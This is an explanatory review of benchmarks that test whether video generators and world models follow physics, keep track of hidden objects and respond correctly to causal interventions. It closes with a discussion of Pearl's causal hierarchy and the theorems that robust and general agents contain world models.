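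The larger models scored higher on some tests and lower on others. Going from 5 to 14 billion parameters raised Wan's score by 0.40 on sliding blocks and 0.32 on free fall but lowered it by 0.05 on momentum. Going from 2 to 14 billion raised Cosmos's score by 0.24 on sliding blocks and lowered it by 0.09 on bounces. The larger Cosmos took 74 minutes to generate a video, compared with 66 for the larger Wan on the same hardware, and scored less than half as much.

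These averages are harder to interpret than they look because they depend on how videos without the basic motion are scored. Thozhiyoor and colleagues first check that each object moves in roughly the expected direction, so that a dropped ball goes down. They write in the main text that they filter out videos that fail this check before scoring, but in the appendix that they give such videos a score of zero. The results fit the appendix. Cosmos 2.5 2B averaged 0.08 on the sliding blocks, and two measured arrival times would give 0.08 only if one block took about 25 times as long as the other. It is much more likely that in most clips the blocks never slid, as in one example the team shows.

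The formula gives high scores to some videos with wrong physics. If one string is twice as long as the other and a generator wrongly makes both pendulums swing in step, the score is still 0.83. No generator averaged more than 0.55 on pendulums, so most of the shortfall there probably comes from bobs that never swung properly. The cylinders are the clearest example of the formula's leniency. A thin-walled hollow cylinder should take 15% longer than a solid one to roll down the slope, but if both arrive together the score is 0.93, almost the same as for the real recordings. Omni's two best results are on the cylinders and the sliding blocks, the two tests where moving both objects in the same way earns nearly full marks.

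In the projectile and momentum tests, guessing which object goes farther would be right about half the time. Scores between 0 and 0.25 therefore mean that most clips had no proper order to compare, because the objects didn't move as expected or moved equally far. In one Veo clip both blocks travel the same distance, and in several Cosmos clips the balls jump onto the blocks. The projectile test is also sensitive to camera movement. When Thozhiyoor and colleagues added an artificial sideways pan of 10% to their real recordings, the projectile score dropped from 1.00 to 0.42, while scores on the other tests barely changed. This matters because generators don't always keep the camera still, even when prompted to.

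### Forty experiments, from free fall to melting ice

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, by Gao and colleagues, measures a much wider range of physics, with 40 tasks that also cover optics, fluids, melting and freezing, magnetism and surface tension. An image generator drew the starting picture for each task. Eight video generators then each made four videos per task, 1,280 in all.

For most tasks, the software computes an error e, such as the difference between H/R and 1/4, and turns it into an indicator between 0 and 1:

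s = 1 / (1 + |e|/a).

The constant a sets how strict the indicator is, since an error equal to a gives 0.5. Each task has one or two indicators, and their average, times 100, is the physical score P. Separately, a VLM gives the video a consistency score C from 0 to 100, depending on whether the objects persist and the events are clear enough to measure. This works as a gate. The composite score is

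0.15C + 0.85P if C is at least 80, and 0.15C otherwise.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the highest average composite, 57.76, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89. CogVideoX1.5-5B came last with 18.81.

In the free-fall task, the generators produced clear, steady videos of the wrong motion. Every video passed the gate, but the average composite score was only 26.6, and about 15 of those points were for consistency. The average physical score was 13.9, roughly the score for a ball whose distances are 60% away from the 1:3:5 pattern.

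In the communicating-vessels task, liquid in a U-shaped tube settles to the same level in both arms. All eight generators scored between 93 and 99.

The third task starts with a stone frozen into a floating piece of ice. While the ice floats, it displaces enough water to balance its own weight and the stone's. Once the ice has melted and the stone lies on the bottom, the stone displaces only its own volume of water, which weighs less than the stone, so the water level should drop. No generator earned any physical points, and the highest composite score, Seedance's 15, comes entirely from consistency. The task gives credit only for a measurable drop after melting, so a clip can score zero without the water rising, either because the ice never finishes melting or because the level changes too little to measure.

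Some tasks depend on a physical value that no picture shows. In one, a block slides up a 30-degree slope and back down, and the software compares its two accelerations with those for a friction coefficient of 0.20. If a generator makes the surface slightly more slippery, with a coefficient of 0.10, the motion obeys the same laws but scores only 0.24 out of 1.

### What a still picture would score

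Gao and colleagues point out that several of the easy tasks involve fairly stable arrangements, which may partly explain the high scores. Their scoring rules can also be used to calculate what a generator would score by repeating the first frame, assuming the VLM accepted the clip.

The communicating vessels are the clearest case. One indicator divides the final difference in level by a length at least as large as the frame's height, with a = 1. The other measures how fast the surfaces are still moving, which is zero in a frozen picture. If the levels in a frozen picture differ by a tenth of the frame's height, which any viewer would notice, the indicators are 0.91 and 1 and the composite is 96, so a score in the nineties doesn't show that any liquid flowed.

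Water expands by 9% when it freezes, and another task checks whether the ice stands that much higher than the water did. Again a = 1, so a clip in which the water doesn't rise at all still gets 0.92 for height. If the container keeps its width, the clip also gets full marks for that, which brings its physical score to 95.9. Wan 2.2's clips averaged 95.8 and MiniMax H3's averaged 95.6. The VLM gave Wan's clips a consistency score of zero, which cancelled their physical score, but it passed all of MiniMax's, for a composite of 96.2. In this task, it is mainly the VLM's score that separates good clips from bad ones.

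In a third task, a board tilts until two blocks of different mass start to slide. They should start at the same moment. Under the scoring rules, a video in which neither block ever moves gets 0.7 on both indicators. With a full consistency score, its total is 74.5, which is higher than the scores of six of the eight generators.

A still picture could also score well on the task with two piles of sand that should have the same slope, if the image generator drew them alike. In the hanging chain task, half of the physical score is for supports at equal height, which the starting picture is supposed to show already. A floating column of ice would pass if the picture happened to show it at the right depth. The task with two charged balls that should repel each other prevents this by setting the physical score to zero if the balls don't visibly move apart. Six of the eight generators scored 15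 or less on it, while Seedance and MiniMax scored above 97, so those two results are much more informative than the high scores for the U-shaped tube. The same rule would be easy to add to other tasks.

Gao and colleagues checked their software on 480 simple animations, 12 per task, in which the objects follow the required relation exactly. With the gate switched off, the animations scored an average of 97.5 out of 100, so the software can measure correct motion when the drawing is clean. Because every animation was correct, the check didn't test whether wrong motion would score low, and on the lenient tasks it often wouldn't.

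The software is a modestly better judge than a VLM. On 917 pairs of generated videos from the same task, the software's measured scores agreed with a human rater on which video was better, or that the two were equal, 51.6% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the VLM. Two people agreed with each other only 56.6% of the time.

### One pendulum, two scores

The Last Exam and Principia both test pendulums of different lengths, so both scoring rules can be applied to the same video. Suppose one pendulum is twice as long as the other, and its period is 1.2 times as long when it should be 1.41 times.

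Principia compares the two ratios directly:

1 − |1.2 − 1.414| / (1.2 + 1.414) = 0.92.

The Last Exam compares the square of the period ratio with the length ratio, so the error is e = |1.2²/2 − 1| = 0.28. For this task a = 0.20, and the indicator is

1 / (1 + 0.28/0.20) = 0.42.

Even the 0.42 depends on which pendulum comes first in the ratio. The formula in the main text of the Last Exam doesn't specify an order, but the detailed task description divides the short pendulum's value by the long one's, which makes the error 0.39 and the indicator 0.34. The task's second indicator measures how regular the swings are. If they are perfectly regular, an indicator of 0.42 gives a physical score of 71. If consistency is also perfect, the composite score is 75.

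The period ratio is about 15% too small. Principia's formula roughly halves that error before subtracting it from 1, while the Last Exam nearly doubles it by squaring the ratio and then divides it by a small constant. Neither rule is wrong, but scores from different benchmarks can't be compared. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 scored 0.42 on Principia and 35.7 on the Last Exam, which doesn't show that it did better on either one.

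### Momentum and energy in collisions

Collisions allow a direct test of conservation laws, because the objects exchange momentum so quickly that outside forces hardly matter. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to car crashes. Its benchmark, CrashTwin, gives a video generator the first frame of a simulated or real crash and a description of the impact. Software then reconstructs the two cars' paths in three dimensions and estimates their velocities in the quarter-second before the impact and the quarter-second after.

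Each car has momentum mv, a quantity with a direction, and the total p should be the same before and after. The momentum residual is

J = |p_after − p_before| / Σ m|v_before|.

The cars' total kinetic energy can fall, because crumpling metal absorbs energy, but it can't rise. The energy residual is the fractional increase in kinetic energy, or zero if there is no increase. Both residuals are ratios, so an error in the overall scale or frame rate cancels, and only the relative masses of the cars matter. However, errors in the estimated depth don't cancel. For real clips, the masses are typical values for the type of vehicle.

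The best generator on momentum, the 14-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2, had an average momentum residual of 0.68 and an energy residual of 0.60. The worst, SkyReel, had 0.96 and 0.95. These large residuals can't be taken at face value, because the reference crashes that the generators were supposed to continue obey the laws and still scored 0.31 and 0.25 on the same test.

Measurement error explains most of that. On simulated crashes, where Chen and colleagues knew the true positions of the cars, the momentum residual was 0.08 and the energy residual was zero. When they reconstructed the same crashes from the video, the momentum residual rose to 0.27 and the energy residual to 0.21.

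A second problem with the generators' scores is that CrashTwin assigns a residual of 1.0 for momentum, angular momentum and energy when the cars in a clip never touch. The averages therefore mix crashes that violate conservation laws with missing crashes, which are failures to follow the prompt. If 93% of SkyReel's clips contained no collision and the rest had the same residuals as the reference crashes, its average residuals would be 0.95 for momentum, 0.96 for angular momentum and 0.95 for energy. The reported figures are 0.96, 0.96 and 0.95. For Cosmos-Predict2 14B, assuming that about half the clips had no collision gives similar agreement. This doesn't prove that missing collisions explain the scores, but the averages give no reason to prefer the explanation that the generated crashes violate conservation laws.

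Conservation tests can also miss an obvious error. If a car drives straight through a parked one without slowing down, total momentum and kinetic energy stay the same, so both residuals are zero. Chen and colleagues show a generated van passing through another vehicle. The Last Exam's collision task can miss this error too, because it compares only the total momentum of two balls before and after they meet. A tester has to check separately that the objects don't overlap.

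*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests conservation laws as part of a much broader benchmark. It has 600 prompts, each with a text-only version and a version with a starting image, and scores videos on 46 dimensions, 25 of them physical. Software alone measures 17 of the physical dimensions, including object shape and angular velocity. A VLM helps measure four more and judges the last four, such as phase changes, without other software. Six generators made videos from both versions of the prompts. The mechanics and conservation dimensions, scored as a group, had the lowest score in ten of the twelve pairings of generator and prompt version, between 18.7 and 30.0 out of 100. Seedance 2.5 scored highest in this group with both versions, consistent with its first place in the Last Exam.

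The scores are low even though the thresholds are lenient. A momentum error below 30% earns the full five points, as does an energy error below 50%. Every generator except Seedance averaged less than two points for momentum, and a score of two already allows an error as large as the momentum itself. The low scores may be partly due to the formula. PVBench divides the error by the size of the momentum, whereas CrashTwin divides it by the sum of the separate objects' momenta. When two balls of equal mass meet head-on at the same speed, their total momentum is zero, so if PVBench's formula uses that total, a tiny tracking error becomes a huge violation.

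Chen and colleagues compared measured scores with scores from a VLM on the same physical dimensions. The measured scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings and the VLM's had 0.14, largely because the VLM gave the maximum score 73.7% of the time. Agreement was 0.83 for energy and 0.64 for momentum, each based on only 15 videos.

Testing energy conservation again depends on knowing the scene's scale. Comparing the potential energy that a falling ball loses with the kinetic energy it gains requires g, and therefore metres and seconds. PVBench gets the metres from software that estimates depth from the picture, and the seconds from the frame rate. By this measure, a ball that falls at 1.81 m/s² gains only 18% of the kinetic energy it should. If the software overestimates the size of the scene by a factor of five, energy in the same clip appears to be almost conserved.

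## Hiding an object and looking again

Tracking software can only measure objects that are in view. To test how a world model handles an object that is out of view, a tester can let an event begin, hide it, and look again later. For example, if a hand knocks over a cup just as the camera turns away, the scene should look as though the event continued while the camera was turned.

When the table comes back into view, there should still be a cup on it (existence). It should be the same cup, with the same colour and handle (identity), and it should now be lying on its side (state). Only the cup's state should have changed, so a model that repeats its last view of the table would get existence and identity right but state wrong.

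The tester often doesn't need to know the exact state. A burning match can only get shorter, and a glass under a running tap can only get fuller, so it may be enough to check the direction of the change.

### Six checks on a turning camera

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, built a benchmark called WRBench around camera turns. They used 25 kinds of scene, such as a bedroom where a cat jumps onto the bed. Each comes in four versions, in which nothing happens, something moves, something changes where it is (someone folds a blanket, for example), or both. The camera either stays still or turns away and comes back. In all, 23 models made 9,600 videos, which go through six checks:

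1. If the model accepts an exact camera path, did the camera follow it?
2. If the model takes camera directions only as text, did the camera turn the right way?
3. Is the picture intact, without cuts or objects that dissolve?
4. While the target is in view, are its position and state right?
5. Did the target leave the view and come back clearly enough to judge?
6. When it came back, were its position and state right?

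Software handles the first three checks. One VLM decides the fifth, and another answers yes-or-no questions for the fourth and sixth. The score is the average probability the second VLM gives to the favourable answers, so a score of 0.62 doesn't mean that 62% of the videos were right.

A video in which the camera never turns away contains no evidence about hidden events. Passing it would reward the model for ignoring the instruction, since an object that stays on screen is easy to keep consistent, and failing it would confuse poor camera control with poor handling of hidden objects. Lu and colleagues therefore give such videos no score on the sixth check, and report separately that only 2,073 videos (22%) had a return that could be judged.

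This share was 73% for Gen3C, which works from a stored 3D reconstruction of the scene, but 1% for WanX2.1 I2V Turbo, which takes camera directions only as text. WanX also had the highest score for state on return, 0.777, but that score is probably based on only three videos, since the seven text-directed models made about 2,100 videos in total, an average of 300 each. Text-directed models also tended to score well while the target was in view, partly because the target rarely left the view in their videos.

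### What the returning view showed

Lu and colleagues conclude that current models resume a scene in the state they left it in, and some of their examples show exactly this. In a video from the model InSpatio World, a cup that someone has knocked over is upright when the camera returns. In another, from VerseCrafter, a person who should have sat down is still standing, although the picture is sharp and the camera moved correctly.

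The average scores on return are harder to explain this way:

| Version of the scene | Position | State |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0.678 | 0.618 |
| Something moves | 0.705 | 0.668 |
| Something changes in place | 0.601 | 0.547 |
| Both | 0.641 | 0.603 |

Models did better when something moved than when nothing happened. If they only resumed the old scene, they should do best when nothing happens, because the old scene is then the right answer. Other problems must be lowering the scores too, such as objects that come back damaged, or a VLM that is unsure of its answers. The fifth check also doesn't require the event to be unfinished when the target leaves. If the cup has already fallen by then, the model only has to keep it as it was.

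The evidence is stronger that changes in place are harder than moves. Adding a change in place lowered the score for state on return by an average of 0.068, while adding a move raised it by 0.038. Gen3C scored 0.711 with moves and 0.559 with changes in place. Lu and colleagues suggest that a move gives the model a new location to track, while a folded blanket stays where it was. But changes in place also lowered the score for position by 0.114 while the object was in full view, so some of the difficulty is in drawing the change at all.

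Larger models were no better at this in two comparisons, neither of which suggests that size alone will solve the problem. Lu and colleagues tested versions of Wan 2.1 with 1.3 and 14 billion parameters, both adapted for camera control. The larger version had a higher share of judgeable returns (18.2% against 13.8%) but a lower score for state on return (0.62 against 0.66). The drop is small, and the two averages come from different sets of roughly 70 and 90 videos, so this is only weak evidence that size hurts. The larger version of Wan 2.2 also scored slightly lower than the smaller one (0.649 against 0.664), even though it did better while objects were in view.

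### Interrupting a process partway through

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) requires an event to be under way when it goes out of view. Its benchmark, STEVO-Bench, has 225 tasks, such as butter melting on a stove or an air mattress deflating. A video generator is prompted to hide the scene behind cardboard or a curtain, or to turn off the lights, and then to reveal the scene again. For models with camera control, the camera turns away and back instead.

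Gemini 3.1 Pro first checks that the process started and that something hid it before it finished. Videos that fail either check drop out. Gemini then judges whether the process progressed while hidden, whether anything physically impossible happened, and whether the scene stayed coherent. The physics check ignores a scene that merely stands still, because the progress check already covers that. A video succeeds only if it passes all three. These are some of the results, in percent:

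| Model | Progressed while hidden | Stayed coherent | Physically possible | Success (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4 | 66.5 | 82.6 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 8.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 7.7 | 58.4 | 52.0 | 0.9 |
| Genie 3 (camera control) | 2.9 | 27.3 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| HunyuanWorldPlay (camera control) | 0.0 | 88.2 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Gen3C (camera control) | 0.0 | 82.4 | 30.6 | 0.0 |

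Ma and colleagues also ran Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro with nothing blocking the view. The process progressed in 84.6% of these videos, compared with 17.4% when something interrupted the view. The success rate was 46.2% without an interruption and 12.4% with one. Both models scored below 12.4% in the main results, so this comparison probably used a different set of tasks. This is the most direct evidence in any of these benchmarks that hiding a process makes models worse at continuing it. Part of the drop may occur because a prompt that also asks for a curtain to fall and rise again is harder to follow.

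The coherence check can wrongly fail videos where the camera turns away. Gemini is told to fail a clip if an intact ice cube is suddenly fully melted, but a correct video can look like that if the ice melts while out of view. There is little sign that this kind of mistake affected the best models' results. If the checks were independent, Veo 3 would succeed in 9.6% of videos and Sora 2 Pro in 7.8%, close to their actual rates.

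People often disagree about whether a process has progressed. On a scale where guessing gives 0.50, human annotators' agreement with one another was 0.62, and Gemini's agreement with them was 0.64. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. But random judging errors would tend to shrink the gap between hidden and visible processes, so they are unlikely to have created it.

### Coming back unchanged

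Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) supply a reference video for every test in *Memobench*. They rendered 196 clips in a game engine and filmed another 164 of events such as a candle burning down or salt dissolving while the camera pans away and back. Ten models received the first frame, a prompt and, if they could use it, the camera movement.

To measure whether the object comes back, segmentation software looks for it by name in each of the n frames where it should be visible again. The Object Reappearance Score is

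S = (1/n) Σ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the software's confidence that it has found the object in frame i, or zero if it finds nothing. HunyuanWorldPlay had the highest score, 0.582, followed by LingBot-World with 0.381. The software looks for a candle and doesn't check whether the candle is shorter, so this is mainly a test of existence.

Gemini answers separate yes-or-no questions about the object's identity, path and state. HunyuanWorldPlay got 55.6% of the memory questions right. Chen and colleagues report that people agreed with Gemini's answers 92.9% of the time across all question types, but they measured this on the reference videos, where the object always comes back correctly. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that Gemini can recognise when an object comes back incorrectly.

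MemoBench also shows that a model can score well while barely moving the camera if the benchmark keeps such videos. LTX-Video barely turned the camera, yet it had the best score on the memory questions, 57.0%, and the third-best reappearance score, 0.330. By contrast, on clips with at least 90 degrees of rotation, Stable Virtual Camera scored 92.4 out of 100 for following the camera path but only 0.012 for reappearance.

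All three benchmarks tested HunyuanWorldPlay. It had the best reappearance score in MemoBench and the best coherence in STEVO-Bench, but showed no progress on hidden processes. In WRBench, its score for state on return was an unremarkable 0.603. The model is comparatively good at making a hidden object reappear but very poor at showing how the object should have changed while out of view. Results across the benchmarks also show that neither good image quality nor accurate camera control ensures that an object returns correctly.

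### Where the object really went

All three benchmarks use a VLM to judge state, at least in part. In *World Observer*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2026) object that a VLM rates whether a reappearance looks natural but cannot verify where the object went. When the camera and a car are both moving, the car's position on the screen doesn't directly show how far it has travelled. In one example, a VLM rated an object's motion as consistent even though the object had stopped while out of view. In another, it rated a car's path as continuous although the car no longer followed its earlier motion.

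Two examples are too few to establish an error rate, and the objection is weaker for a cup, because a single frame shows whether it is upright. The objection is serious for moving objects, because VLMs judge times and distances poorly in ordinary videos.

Choi and colleagues measure the movement instead. Software outlines the object, estimates its depth and computes its position in three dimensions, once just before it leaves the view and once just after it returns. If d is the displacement between those positions and r is the displacement in the reference video, adjusted for the time out of view, the score is

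max(0, d·r / max(|d|, |r|)²).

A car that should have travelled ten metres scores 1 if it did, 0.5 if it travelled five or twenty metres in the right direction, and 0 if it stood still. A second version of the score replaces r with the object's motion before it disappeared. Objects that never leave or never come back have no displacement to measure, so a separate figure gives the share of objects that leave and return.

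An error in the estimated depth can distort the measurement by making a stationary car seem to have moved. A car may also brake while it is out of view, and both scores would penalise this unless the reference car braked too.

### Keeping track of what is out of view

World Observer is also the name of a model that Choi and colleagues designed to avoid these failures. It generates two videos at once, an ordinary camera view and a low-resolution panorama covering all directions. A pedestrian who leaves the camera view keeps walking in the panorama, so when the camera turns back, the network can draw on the panorama for that same moment. Four sharp still images of the surroundings help the network restore fine detail.

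On 100 clips from a driving simulator, adding the panorama raised the displacement score from 0.387 to 0.531, but the share of objects that left and returned as they should fell from 0.674 to 0.580. If the missing objects count as zero, the gain is smaller, from about 0.26 to 0.31. A version with two panoramas from different places reached about 0.38, though it also had extra training on simulated footage. The model needs a panorama to start from, which a robot with one forward-facing camera wouldn't have.

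Other systems store information about the hidden part of the scene, which so far has helped more with bringing objects back than with updating them. Ma and colleagues found that VMem, which has a memory module, recalled the opening view accurately but left the scene unchanged. HyDRA, which retrieves memories of moving objects, had the lowest WRBench score for state on return, 0.445. In one HyDRA video, a back garden became a city square when the camera turned far enough.

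LiveWorld also simulates what hidden subjects do. Its share of judgeable returns in WRBench was 39.6%, about twice that of the camera-controlled Wan 2.1 14B, which uses the same underlying model. But its score for state on return was slightly lower, 0.600 against 0.621. In one video that Lu and colleagues examined, one seated person came back as two people.

*WorldCraft* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stores the hidden object's position explicitly. The user selects an object and draws its path, which the system converts into coordinates that don't depend on where the camera points. The stored position keeps changing along this path while the object is off screen. When the camera returns, the system blocks stored frames that would pull the object back to its old place and keeps others as a guide to its appearance. Gu and colleagues report that this works even when the object is out of view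 for four successive stretches of generated video, although the training data contained no such off-screen movements. However, the user supplies the motion, so the model doesn't have to predict where the object would go.

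## Changing one cause at a time

A lit candle should be shorter when the camera returns to it. A model that gets this right may have learned that the flame uses up the wax, or only that candles tend to be shorter later in a video. To find out which, a tester can start from the same scene with the candle unlit. When the camera returns, the candle should be its original height, and the rest of the room should look much as it did before.

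*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* says that a useful world model must predict what changes under intervention, as well as which observations occur together. How much a test can establish by changing one cause at a time depends on the causal question it addresses.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Observation is about which things occur together, such as how likely a car is to slow down if its brake lights come on. Intervention is about what happens when someone sets one factor from outside and leaves the others alone, such as whether the car will slow down if a mechanic turns on the brake lights by hand. A counterfactual is about how a particular past event would have gone if something had been different, such as whether a car that stopped just short of a cyclist would still have stopped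 in time if the driver had braked half a second later.

Pearl writes the three probabilities as P(y | x), P(y | do(x)) and P(yₓ | x′, y′). His note *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains the last one as the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

A structural causal model can answer all three kinds of question. Each variable has a function that computes it from its direct causes and from background factors that the model doesn't explain. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its function with a fixed value and keeps the other functions. To answer a counterfactual question, one works out from the observed case what the background factors must have been, changes one variable, and recomputes the rest with the same background factors. *Causal programming* (2018) describes this as comparing two parallel worlds with the same background factors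 and functions.

Suppose a box leaves someone's hand at 2 m/s and slides one metre. How far would it have slid at 4 m/s? Friction stops a box after a distance d = v²/2μg, where μ is the friction coefficient. The observed slide gives μ = 0.20, so at 4 m/s the box would have slid four metres. The interventional question, how far a box slides if someone pushes it at 4 m/s, has no single answer when the friction coefficient is unknown. For μ between 0.2 and 0.6, the distance ranges from 1.4 to 4.1 metres.

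*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that complete answers about counterfactuals determine the answers about interventions, which in turn determine the answers about observations, because an observation is an intervention that sets nothing. The reverse doesn't hold. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that observations almost never settle every question about interventions. In ordinary road footage, cars with lit brake lights slow down, so a video generator that modeled the lights as the cause of the slowing would make no errors there. A robot's world model can make a similar mistake and predict success for a grasp that fails.

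### A lamp with two possible wirings

Experiments don't settle every counterfactual either, as an example with two coins shows. X and U are independent fair coins that come up 0 or 1, and U is hidden. In one model, Y = U. In the other, Y = X xor U, which is 1 if exactly one of the coins is 1.

| X | U | Y = U | Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

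A staircase lamp illustrates both models. X is the downstairs switch, Y is the lamp, and U is an upstairs switch that someone sets at random every morning, out of sight. In the xor model, either switch can change the lamp, as on a normal staircase. In the copy model, the downstairs switch is disconnected.

If someone finds the downstairs switch in a random position each day and notes whether the lamp is on, they will see all four combinations equally often, whichever model is true. If they choose the position themselves, the lamp is still on half the time. Forcing the lamp on or off never moves the switch. Observing the switch and lamp, or intervening on them, therefore can't distinguish the models.

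If the switch was at 0 and the lamp was off on a given day, U must have been 0 in both models. If the switch had been at 1 that day, the lamp would still have been off in the copy model but on in the xor model. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) uses the same pair of models to make this point.

The gap grows with the size of the system. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) considers m such pairs of variables, each with either of the two wirings. That makes 2ᵐ possible models, and knowing the result of every possible intervention would not help anyone identify the right one. The gap also exists when variables can take more than two values. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) describes a version with n values, in which one model ignores the input and the other never gives the same output for two different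 inputs, yet both give the same results in every experiment.

A homeowner could flip the downstairs switch twice on the same day to see whether it works, which replays the same case with the same background. Most real events can't be replayed. Once a glass has broken, for example, nobody can drop it intact again. A simulator can replay an event, and so, in a sense, can a video generator. The tester keeps the random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, and changes one thing in the input. But this only shows how the generator's output depends on its input when the noise stays the same. The noise may not represent anything in the scene, such as the friction under a box.

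### What robust agents must have learned

People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 for the claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The theorem itself shows much less, since it would accept a controller that always does the same thing. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a stronger result about agents that cope with changes to their environment. They count anything that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal as an agent, including a predictor that tries to keep its errors small. Their proof rests on these assumptions:

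- The agent does nearly as well as possible after any change in a large class. The class includes setting, shifting or flipping any variable in the environment, and random mixtures of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its reward.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so no single decision is always best.

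Except in some finely tuned cases, the agent's decisions then contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the reward. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is perfect. If the agent falls slightly short, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

The method finds the point at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether an unseen lamp is on. When someone turns on the switch, the lamp lights with an unknown probability p. The tester tells the agent that someone will turn on the switch with probability q and will otherwise force the lamp off. The lamp is then on with probability pq, so the agent should guess "on" only if pq is more than a half. The tester gradually raises q. If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.625,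 then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. The tester can repeat the test with the switch turned off, and if the probability is different, the switch affects the lamp.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that makes equally good decisions there would need the same knowledge.

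The theorem assumes that an agent makes good decisions after changes to every variable, including ones it can't see. A benchmark changes only a few factors, so passing one is weaker evidence of a causal model than the paper's title suggests. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, but less of it. They also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions, so an agent that decides badly either lacks such a model or uses it poorly.

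Even perfect robustness doesn't guarantee correct counterfactuals, because the reconstruction only covers interventions. If nobody can touch the hidden upstairs switch, the best guess about the lamp after any change is the same for both wirings, so an agent can always make the best guess without knowing whether the downstairs switch works.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises two objections. One is that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, while the theorem's agent learns of them directly. A coauthor of the paper replied, rightly it seems, that discovering a change is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must know at least as much as the theorem's agent.

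The other objection is that the theorem is about behaviour. The tester chooses the variables, such as salt intake and blood pressure, and reconstructs the causal beliefs that the agent's decisions imply about them. Choosing diet and life expectancy instead would give a different "world model" for the same agent. Nothing shows that the agent uses either model internally. That may not matter to someone who only needs to know how the agent will act, but it matters to anyone who wants to find the model inside the network.

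The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment would exclude most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change their surroundings.

### What general agents must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

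The agent's choices then reveal the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, suppose a robot's grasp works with unknown probability P. The tester gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, by succeeding at most k times in 50 attempts or by succeeding more than k times. The robot must commit to one with its first action. A capable robot picks the likelier one, so the tester can estimate P from the value of k at which the robot's choice flips. This goal has 101 sub-goals, one for the first action and two for each attempt. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. With only five attempts, it is off by at most 0.24.

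The theorem needs these longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They tested the method with longer goals on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered probabilities was still low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

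Full visibility is the most restrictive assumption, since real agents rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes it and also allows agents that act partly at random, although the recovered model is then less accurate. The theorem shows that the agent's choices encode the information, but it still doesn't show that the agent plans with it.

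Despite its paper's title, the 2025 theorem requires agents to have less causal knowledge than the 2024 theorem does. Suppose a switch and its lamp always change together between one time step and the next. The table of probabilities shows how likely each combination of their states is after each action, but usually not which one controls the other. An agent can achieve every goal in that environment without knowing which controls which, but it needs to know if someone rewires the lamp.

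Neither theorem helps much with a video generator that produces one convincing clip. The generator doesn't pursue a sequence of goals, so the 2025 theorem doesn't apply. It could count as a predictor under the 2024 theorem, but the tester would have to change one factor after another and check that its predictions remain good.

### Changing the view, the scene or the object

Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026), in *CRONOS*, did this for four factors. They used a game engine to render three events: an object rolls off an edge and falls, one object hits another, and an object rolls behind something and comes out again. They then changed the camera viewpoint, the surroundings, the type of object or its appearance, one at a time. (In the hiding event the viewpoint stays fixed, because moving the camera could reveal the object.)

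A new viewpoint or colour shouldn't affect the motion, but a heavier object or a higher edge may. Each version of a scene therefore has its own three reference videos, with different physical parameters, and the generated video only has to resemble the closest one. The generator receives a prompt with either one frame or five. The five frames also show how fast the object is moving.

A video succeeds only if it passes every check. The background has to stay still, the motion has to resemble a reference, and the objects have to keep their appearance and shape without disappearing. A VLM also has to find the event physically plausible. These are some of the average scores:

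| Model | Frames given | Stable background | Physically plausible | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 36% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 5 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 30% |
| Cosmos 2.5 2B | 5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 23% |
| Wan 2.2 14B | 1 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 20% |
| Cosmos 2.5 14B | 5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 14% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 6% |

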